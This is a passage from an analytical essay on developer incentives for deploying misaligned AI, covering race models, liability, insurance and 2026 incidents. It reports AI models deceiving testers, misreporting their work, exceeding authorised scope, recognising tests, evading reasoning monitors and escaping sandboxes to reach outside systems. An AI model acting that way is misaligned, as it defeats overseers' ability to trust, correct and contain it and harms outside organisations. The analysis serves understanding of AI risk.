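He worries more about a system that has shown it can do valuable work than about one that is plainly useless, which he doesn't expect anyone to deploy. He imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they work for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, plan election campaigns and invent military strategies, but they don't care about people and would take power if that got them more food. When the next pandemic starts, people will face strong pressure to let them design the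 vaccine. Candidates and generals who refuse their help will lose to those who accept it, and each new use will give the chimpanzees a little more influence.

Hidden misalignment adds to the temptation to deploy, because the developer sees the system's good work but not the fault. Testing may miss some faults by chance, but a system may also have goals that deployment would serve and understand what its testers want to see. Such a system has a reason to behave well until the developer releases it, so good test results are weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

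A system's ability to recognise tests can greatly affect a developer's decision to deploy it. Suppose that one system in ten has a hidden fault that would lead to catastrophe, and that sound systems always pass the tests. If nine out of ten faulty systems fail, a system that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. If faulty systems can recognise the tests and nine out of ten pass, the chance is about 9 per cent. A developer that knew the chance was about 9 per cent, and thought that stopping would prevent the catastrophe, would stop if it valued the future more than 11 times as much as what it would give up. If it wrongly trusted the tests and believed the chance was about 1 per cent, it would stop only if it valued the future more than 91 times as much.

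A single developer making this mistake may also be enough for a dangerous system to be deployed. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a dangerous system as safe, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win the auction. The chance that at least one developer goes wrong is lower when developers use similar tests, because they will often make the same mistakes.

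Carlsmith gives the third premise a probability of only 40 per cent because he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems and developers to watch for deception. Pretending to be aligned would also serve a system's goals only if those goals were fairly specific. He thinks developers could still deploy a misaligned system without being deceived, either because it is profitable and they overestimate their ability to control it, or because they fear being overtaken by competitors.

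### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

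A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one of them reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the reduction costs it ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the two effects balance, at

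*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and greater hostility both reduce safety. Safety rises with μ, because cutting corners gains a team less when capability decides most of the race.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race in which μ is 1, and shows the probability of disaster.

| Teams | Hostility, *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
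|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These races become more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a strong competitor close behind cuts its own safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the risk. But if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut safety.

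The model makes several pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some alignment work makes a system more useful. It also assumes that teams choose only once and can't react if a rival slows down. A hostility of 1 is also extreme, since most executives would presumably prefer a competitor's success to a disaster. When hostility is 0.5, two ignorant teams both choose full safety. The model leaves out a developer's fear that someone will steal its system, which may be a further reason to hurry.

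### When the people in charge would lose too

In the race model, the winner takes the risk even though a disaster would leave it with nothing. This counts against the common reply to Grace that executives won't risk their own lives and companies. But the reply has much truth in it. Carlsmith notes that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Everyone involved in making a doomsday virus would have a strong reason to keep it in the laboratory. An AI system that turns against people may well start with the company that runs it, because that company can switch it off.

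But a small chance of personal ruin does not stop everyone. People have risked their lives for money, glory, military victory and scientific discovery, and each deployment may add only a little to the danger. There is also some experimental evidence about risks borne entirely by the person who takes them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played in pairs as competing developers. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

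Players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned. The chance of this depended on how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions of the game. If the maximum was 60 per cent and a player had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds, the chance was 30 per cent. Players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum was 90 per cent, and how often they chose it did not differ significantly between the 60 and 90 per cent versions.

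Their opponents' choices seemed to matter more. After an opponent chose unsafely, a player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 times as high. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so other researchers need to repeat the work. People who can lose only their winnings from a short game may also behave differently from executives who could lose their lives. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models made more extreme choices than people did in the same kind of race.

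Some theorists argue that even a disaster that ruined everyone wouldn't deter a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reasons that if the disaster would be the same no matter who deploys, it doesn't affect the choice between deploying and letting a rival do so. In a simple example, two companies are ready to deploy, and the first to do so wins 100 if nothing goes wrong. There is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that harms both companies equally, whichever of them caused it.

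| Loss to each company in a disaster | Deploy first | Wait, if the rival is certain to deploy | Wait, if the rival deploys half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | −40 | −120 | −60 |
| 6,000 | −1,120 | −1,200 | −600 |

When the rival is certain to deploy, going first is better by 80 in both rows, because the size of the disaster cancels out. Both companies would have preferred that neither deployed, which would have given each of them zero. Tan calls the conditions under which companies deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it widens as the disaster gets worse. Smaller disasters that serve as warnings wouldn't stop the race either, because they wouldn't change the prize for winning.

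The last column shows that a company facing a loss of 6,000 does much better by waiting if there is an even chance that its rival will wait too. In Grace's terms, Tan sets *q* to zero, so no amount of concern for the future can justify stopping. Tan's defense is that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to continue. He contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where the players choose before the race starts and mutual restraint is stable if the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first.

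### Whether developers can slow down together

A developer might raise *q* by making its own restraint depend on its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause AI development at any time. Safety research advances steadily in the background. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profits, so any restraint comes from self-interest.

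Suppose that two firms' profits each grow by 20 per cent a year if they race and 10 per cent if they keep pace with safety research, and that racing carries a constant risk of disaster. Both do better by slowing down together if that risk is above 10 per cent a year. They may still race, since each may profit by pulling ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the danger is low. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high enough, racing is in neither firm's interest.

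Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a new system can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by breaking an understanding. In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, information was dangerous because teams choose only once and can use it only to decide how much risk to take. Firms in the newer model can use it to check on each other and to start racing again if the other cheats. Developers see and respond to one another's releases, but they often can't see what a competitor is running internally. They could therefore benefit from sharing more about their internal systems, provided they can still change course after learning that a rival is close behind.

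Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about what developers would do on their own. Gan models three laboratories that each choose what share of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for all three to maximise their joint gain, the same progress would take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent.

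Gan uses the model to work out why the laboratories hurry. The model measures risk as a cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the hazard by 0.083. The laboratories discount the future by only 0.25 per cent a month, so a laboratory that bore all the hazard its speed adds would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Each bears just a third of that hazard, so it would require a reduction of 0.0075. Impatience and shared harm therefore explain less than a tenth of the reduction that racing laboratories turn down. The rest must come from the contest for commercial leadership.

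These figures describe a scenario, not how likely it is. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, and chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest produces that speed. Gan's laboratories choose a fixed pace and collect their reward at the end, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn money throughout and can respond to each other. These differences probably explain much of why a serious shared danger restrains the firms in one model and not in the other.

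According to Gan, one laboratory that slows down alone achieves far less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow down only partly. More safety research would help, but much less than slowing down. If all three laboratories raised the share of computing they devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent and kept racing, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to controls and audits but sets no penalties or speed limit. In Gan's model, it could reduce risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race.

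The history of other technologies suggests that restraint is possible. Carlsmith mentions that several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and that scientists have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. He also says that, in 1950, he would have expected more countries to acquire nuclear weapons than have. But human cloning offers little commercial advantage, and governments could see nuclear accidents when they happened. A developer that misses a hidden fault in an AI system may have no such warning until the system is in wide use.

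### Making the developer pay

Economists usually recommend charging whoever causes an externality for the harm. If AI developers had to pay for the harm they caused, their private loss would be closer to the social loss. Drug companies also compete to be first, but as Carlsmith observes, they haven't abandoned safety, possibly because regulators, courts and customers punish those that do.

Even imperfect liability can persuade an owner to switch to an aligned system when the harm is moderate. In the example at the start, the owner of an unaligned system expected to lose 2 from its misbehaviour, other people lost 48, and he would have switched to the aligned version if his own loss had risen above 6. He would switch if the victims could recover a tenth of their losses, which would raise his loss to 6.8, but not if they could recover only a twentieth, which would raise it to 4.4.

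Recovering even a tenth may be difficult. Bengio and colleagues explain that ordinary negligence, contract and criminal law already applies to AI companies, but that victims may struggle to connect an injury to a particular design choice. Companies keep much of the relevant information private. The model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the user can each blame the others. Assigning responsibility is even harder when AI agents act with little supervision.

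A fine avoids some of these problems because a regulator doesn't have to find a victim. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third, which would make the maximum fine about $1.5 billion. That is roughly a week's revenue at the company's October rate. The fine is based on the previous year's sales, so it lags behind the revenue of a company that has been growing quickly.

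A developer that saw a one in four chance of the maximum fine would count it as a $375 million loss. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's newest models earned about $2 billion a month after computing costs. A month's delay would lose only part of this, because customers could keep using older models. The fine might therefore discourage a developer from breaking the rules for a small gain, but not when a delay would drive away many of its customers. The Act also allows the European Commission to order a model off the market, which could be a much greater threat. Both penalties apply only if the developer breaks a rule, and a developer can follow every rule and still release a system with an undiscovered fault.

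Insurance could make a developer pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose a careless developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a careful one has a 0.1 per cent chance. An insurer that could tell them apart would charge the careless developer about $100 million a year and the careful one about $10 million, before adding its own costs, so being careful would save $90 million a year. If the insurer can't tell them apart, both pay the same premium and being careful saves nothing. Insurers price car insurance using millions of past accidents, but they have no such record of AI systems seizing power. They may also refuse to cover a disaster that would produce claims from all their customers at once. American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by making operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident.

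A developer cannot pay more for the harm it causes than it and its insurers own. Suppose a company has assets of $100 billion and runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most its assets, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would not spend $5 billion to remove the risk, even though the benefit to society would be 20 times the cost. Doubling the damages a court could award would not change this, because the company is already bankrupt at $100 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

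The largest developers are worth far more than $100 billion, but a disaster could cause more damage than they are worth. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, around six times the combined valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Those valuations would probably collapse after a disaster, and victims would have to compete with computing suppliers for whatever remained. No court could enforce liability after human extinction.

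Tan argues that liability can still help prevent the worst outcomes, because a developer doesn't know in advance whether a misaligned system will cause a disaster that people survive. The possibility of having to pay for a survivable disaster gives the developer a reason to fix a fault that might otherwise have killed everyone. The argument is fair when a survivable disaster is more likely and the developer can afford to pay. But in Tan's model, liability removes the suicide region only when it reaches twice the loss that a catastrophe causes each player, and no company could pay that much if the loss is anything like ruin.

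Tan therefore also proposes that the winner share the prize. In the earlier example with two companies, if the possible loss is 600, splitting the 100 equally would give each company −80 whether it deployed first or waited, so neither would gain by rushing. This would not require either company to pay after a catastrophe. However, the companies would need to agree to share before either was confident of winning, and trust the winner to hand over half of a very large prize.

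A government can instead require proof of safety before deployment, a rule that doesn't depend on what a developer could pay afterwards. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a limit. The project assumes that this would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. However, an AI system might recognise the assessors' tests, and a developer that expected to fail would have a strong incentive to show them as little as possible.

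## What developers did in 2026 when their systems misbehaved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had done badly in the company's own safety tests. This was one of several decisions that year that bear on what a developer will do when it discovers that its system works against its owner. One prediction is that the developer will lose interest in deploying the system, because nobody wants one like that, and the opposing prediction is that it will deploy the system anyway, because the system's work is too valuable to give up.

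### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, and expected it to handle complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking first. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it would use outside tools when this was unsafe.

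The same model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to repair a program, but the agent lacks permission to open one of the files. A lazy agent gives up, while one that is too persistent looks for another way to open it. The customer would like the agent to stop and ask, but if it asks too often, he does much of the work himself. OpenAI therefore gave up an improvement along with the faults, which makes this a performance tax of the kind Leike described.

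The company still had other models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month, and at its developer conference, the day after it confirmed the cancellation, it upgraded its cheaper Sol model to GPT-6.1. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost. If the 6.1 models were similarly close, many customers would hardly have missed GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that shelves a model also keeps the weights and can train them further, or apply what it has learned to the next version.

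OpenAI's sales give a rough idea of what the decision cost. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue had not changed in two months and was nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal projections. This suggests a projection of about $62 billion and a gap of $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. If the gap opened steadily over the two months, OpenAI lost about $1 billion in sales. The missing model probably caused only part of this, since prices and competitors' products also affect sales.

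A loss of $1 billion is less than a tenth of a per cent of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation. An owner who cared only about money would have made the same decision if he expected releasing the model to reduce the company's value by a tenth of a per cent, which another embarrassing incident could easily have done. OpenAI may have had better motives, but money alone could explain the decision.

### What OpenAI released instead

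In mid-November, nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI also charged 20 per cent less for it than for GPT-6 Astra.

The new model had faults too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, quotes from the system card, which reports OpenAI's safety tests. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests, but it was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading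 monitors that read its written reasoning.

OpenAI seems to have required, roughly, that a new model be no worse than the one already on sale. It shelved GPT-6.1, which was more deceptive than its predecessor. It released GPT-6.2, which was about as well aligned as GPT-6 on most measures, despite some deterioration. Under such a standard, a new model can pass even if it shares its predecessor's faults. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

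Small declines could also add up over several releases without any one looking serious enough to stop a launch. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores already mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. He doesn't measure this effect, but OpenAI found that the new model recognises tests more often, which gives his view some support.

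### Pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. In July, two models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped, and had moved resources to safety.

OpenAI had resumed training by 20 September. That day, a research model other than GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to work offline, gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools.

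An Associated Press story, published in The Siasat Daily as *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*, places the pause after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had visited government websites without authorisation. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October. An 11-day pause would have started on 20 September, so it probably began with the research model's escape, several days before the public heard about it.

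During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and blocked its training systems from accessing the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after training resumed.

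A day earlier, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had publicly reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. By then, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

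OpenAI restarted after eleven days, though it had once needed nine months to align GPT-3. It could restart so soon partly because most of the repairs it described concerned containment. Cutting off internet access and patching software make it harder for a misaligned model to do damage, but they don't change what the model tends to do. OpenAI found a fault in the system, gave it fewer permissions and kept using it. Neither prediction quite fits this case, because OpenAI took the fault seriously and still wanted the system.

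Anthropic faced a similar choice. In July, it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was not slowing development broadly at that point.

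The same risk report described an unreleased model, Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the strongest model Anthropic had made available. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but this may not have been much of a sacrifice. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell, and it was using Model 2 heavily for its own programming, agentic work and data generation.

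A company may therefore still use a model internally after withholding it from customers, with fewer users but for more sensitive work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the share prospectus, in which Anthropic warns that misaligned models in internal use could undermine its safety research or introduce faults into the training of later models. Anthropic has a strong reason to watch for this, since it would bear some of the harm. It estimated that the risk was still low, but said it was less confident in this estimate than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in the models' abilities.

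### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company dropped this commitment in February 2026 and replaced it with safety roadmaps, which are goals it publishes and grades itself against.

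Tech Trenches is a critical blog, and Anthropic Lies' *Longitudinal review* comes from an anonymous site openly hostile to the company, so neither is a good guide to Anthropic's motives. But the *Longitudinal review* concedes that the change is "not proof of bad faith". It reports that Anthropic said parts of its earlier theory of how to bring about change had not worked, and that the new policy made some decisions to delay depend more on what competitors do.

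This is the same reasoning as in the case of Grace's project head, who achieves little by stopping if a rival will soon cause the same catastrophe. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a related warning in Anthropic's prospectus that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic cannot remove by itself.

Keeping the promise would also have become far more expensive. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the commitment, according to Tech Trenches, and about $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). A pause that reduced the company's value by 1 per cent would have cost $40 million at the first valuation and $20 billion at the second. This increase shows why a company might regret having promised to pause, but not that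 pausing had become a worse idea, since the possible harm from its models had presumably grown as well.

Anthropic changed its policy five months before it disclosed that Claude had reached outside organisations, so the change was not a response to those incidents, but it affects how the company can respond to future ones. A developer will often pause without having promised to if it loses little by doing so, as OpenAI did for eleven days. A binding promise matters when the developer would lose more by stopping than it would willingly accept at the time, but that is also when it has the strongest reason to withdraw the promise.

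### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. He argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to work on alignment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea and warned that companies didn't yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems.

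These statements fit models in which each developer would prefer that everyone slowed down but fears doing so alone. They were also easy to make, because both companies could recommend a year-long pause without taking one. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than a thirtieth as long. The two leading developers might gain from an agreement that preserved their positions, though they would have to give up a lot of income while it lasted.

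The objections came from people with different interests. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, dismissed warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives". A slowdown would make his company's chips less urgent to buy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, agreed that some caution was warranted but wanted companies to manage the risks themselves. President Trump pointed to the economic benefits of AI and called the fear that it could endanger humanity a "hoax", though politicians in both main parties had backed limits on AI development.

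Opponents also argued that restrictions in the United States would let China move ahead. Each company makes the same argument about its competitors. The objection is weaker if China would agree to similar limits, or if its developers rely on American progress for much of their own.

Anthropic's position became harder to interpret when it went public. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. However, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei said on the day the shares began trading that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment for as long as necessary and would not bend to business or political pressure.

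The new shareholders may struggle to apply that pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the law requires the company to balance their financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Trustees with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. The founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and thezvi concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Whether the company shows restraint therefore depends largely on what the founders want.

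Anthropic may find pressure from its suppliers harder to resist. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes an agreement under which Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing from December 2026. If a pause left a tenth of the SpaceXAI chips idle for a year, Anthropic would still pay more than $3.7 billion for them. It could use some of them to serve existing customers, but only if those customers wanted more of the older models.

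### Revenue after the incidents

Both companies sold much more in the quarter when the incidents came to light than in the previous quarter. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* gives Anthropic's results. OpenAI's results come from reports of a presentation to investors, including PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

| In billions of dollars | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
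|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Anthropic's operating result | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| OpenAI's revenue | about 6.7 | about 10 |
| OpenAI's operating result | −10.1 | −10.9 |

Customers did not leave in large numbers. About 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, slightly more than in the previous quarter. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned more than 13 times as much as in the same period of 2025.

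The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's growth to competitive new models, lower prices and agents that automate customers' work. Concern about safety could still have cost the company substantial revenue without making its sales fall. Revenue might have grown by 60 per cent rather than 50 per cent without the incidents, and the table would look the same. The table therefore doesn't show that buyers don't care about misalignment.

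Worried customers also had few obvious alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their systems had reached outside organisations, so switching between them would have done little to avoid the problem. Many customers had built their procedures around one supplier and could not have left within a few weeks. Sales after an incident at only one of two similar developers would be better evidence of how customers respond, especially if customers explained why they stayed or left.

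Most of the known victims were outsiders. The models reached other organisations during training or tests, while the people who paid for ChatGPT or Claude carried on with their work. These customers kept paying, so they did not punish suppliers heavily for harm to others, as one would expect with an externality. This is much weaker evidence of what they would do if an agent damaged their own systems.

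OpenAI's figures look worse after September, since annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November. This was after the cancellation and the second pause, but for some of those weeks OpenAI also had no new Astra to sell. Either lost trust or the missing product could have kept revenue flat. The starting point is also uncertain. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that an earlier annualised figure of about $70 billion became $50 billion partly because of a change in accounting.

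One large customer, the US government, did stop buying from Anthropic in 2026, but because of a safeguard rather than an accident. The company had refused to allow some lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said that he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a risk to national security. Nolan reports that Anthropic challenged this in court and won in August, but that an appeals court upheld the designation in September. The prospectus warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A developer that considered only its customers' reactions might have concluded that refusing a request can lose more business than an accident.

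Investors were not much deterred either. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the shares still closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Shareholders can lose no more than they paid, however much damage the company does, so the share price leaves out most of the harm to other people. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes advises treating rogue agents as an operational risk that could bring legal claims, tighter regulation, higher security costs and a loss of business customers' trust, all of which are private losses.

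Some of them may grow. Moran reports that advocacy organisations are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. But the prospectus warns that a catastrophe could cost more than the whole insurance industry can cover, in which case the victims would probably recover only part of their losses.

### Faults that were found

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests had revealed the faults. OpenAI's monitors also caught the September escape within minutes. If a model had hidden its aims until release, the tests would have given OpenAI no reason to stop the launch. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its ability to measure alignment may decline as its models get better at hiding their objectives.

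The developers also made these decisions under close scrutiny. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation after the Wall Street Journal reported it, one day before technology executives were due to meet the president. By then reporters, politicians and outside evaluators had spent two months examining the company's conduct. A new incident involving a model that OpenAI's own safety staff had judged unfit would have been very hard to defend. A developer that found the same faults under less scrutiny, and told nobody, might have decided differently.

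Nobody outside the companies can count how often a developer finds a fault, judges it tolerable and releases the system anyway, because the developer may never mention it. Cancelled launches, by contrast, attract attention. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and published several unflattering results about it, which suggests that the company doesn't hide everything it finds.

OpenAI also lost little by being cautious. It lost eleven days of training in September and perhaps $1 billion in sales, and it had other new models to offer in the meantime. A fault that took six months to correct would be a much harder test of a developer's caution. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express, so a developer that paused for six months while its rivals carried on could lose a lot of business.

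## Stealing model weights

A developer that shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, can keep the weights and train them further. Anyone who stole those weights could run a model that the developer had judged unfit for customers, without waiting for the developer to fix it. Whether a thief would want to do this depends on what the theft would cost, how they could use the model, and whether its faults would deter them.

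### The thief's calculation

Let *G* be what the stolen weights would be worth to a thief beyond the best model he could get without stealing, allowing for the chips, staff and customers he lacks. Let *p* be the chance that the theft succeeds, *K* the cost of the attempt, *r* the chance that somebody identifies him, and *R* what he would then lose to retaliation. On average, theft pays when

*pG* > *K* + *rR*.

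The table applies this to three thieves who want a leading developer's newest model. The numbers are invented, and the sums are in millions of dollars.

| | Criminal group | Rival company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Gain if it succeeds, *G* | 20 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of the attempt, *K* | 1 | 50 | 200 |
| Chance of identification, *r* | 20% | 30% | 50% |
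| Cost of retaliation, *R* | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Average result | −2.6 | −1,350 | +1,800 |

Criminals can break into large technology companies cheaply. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) describes Lapsus$, a hacking group that he says was close to being a gang of teenagers. Without very advanced tools, the group stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft, along with the usernames and passwords of 71,000 Nvidia employees. But the weights of a leading model are much larger than source code, and RAND (2024) argues that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice.

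A criminal who got the weights could afford to use them on a small scale. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). But a free open-weight model would write fraudulent letters almost as well, so *G* is small. The criminal might earn more by offering to sell the weights back to the developer, but he could not prove that he had kept no copy.

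A rival company has far more to gain. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's newest models would be worth between $600 million and $3 billion to a competitor. But a large company also has the most to lose if it is caught, because a court can seize its assets and its customers can leave. It has lawful alternatives too, such as hiring the other company's researchers, who know how to build both the current model and the next one.

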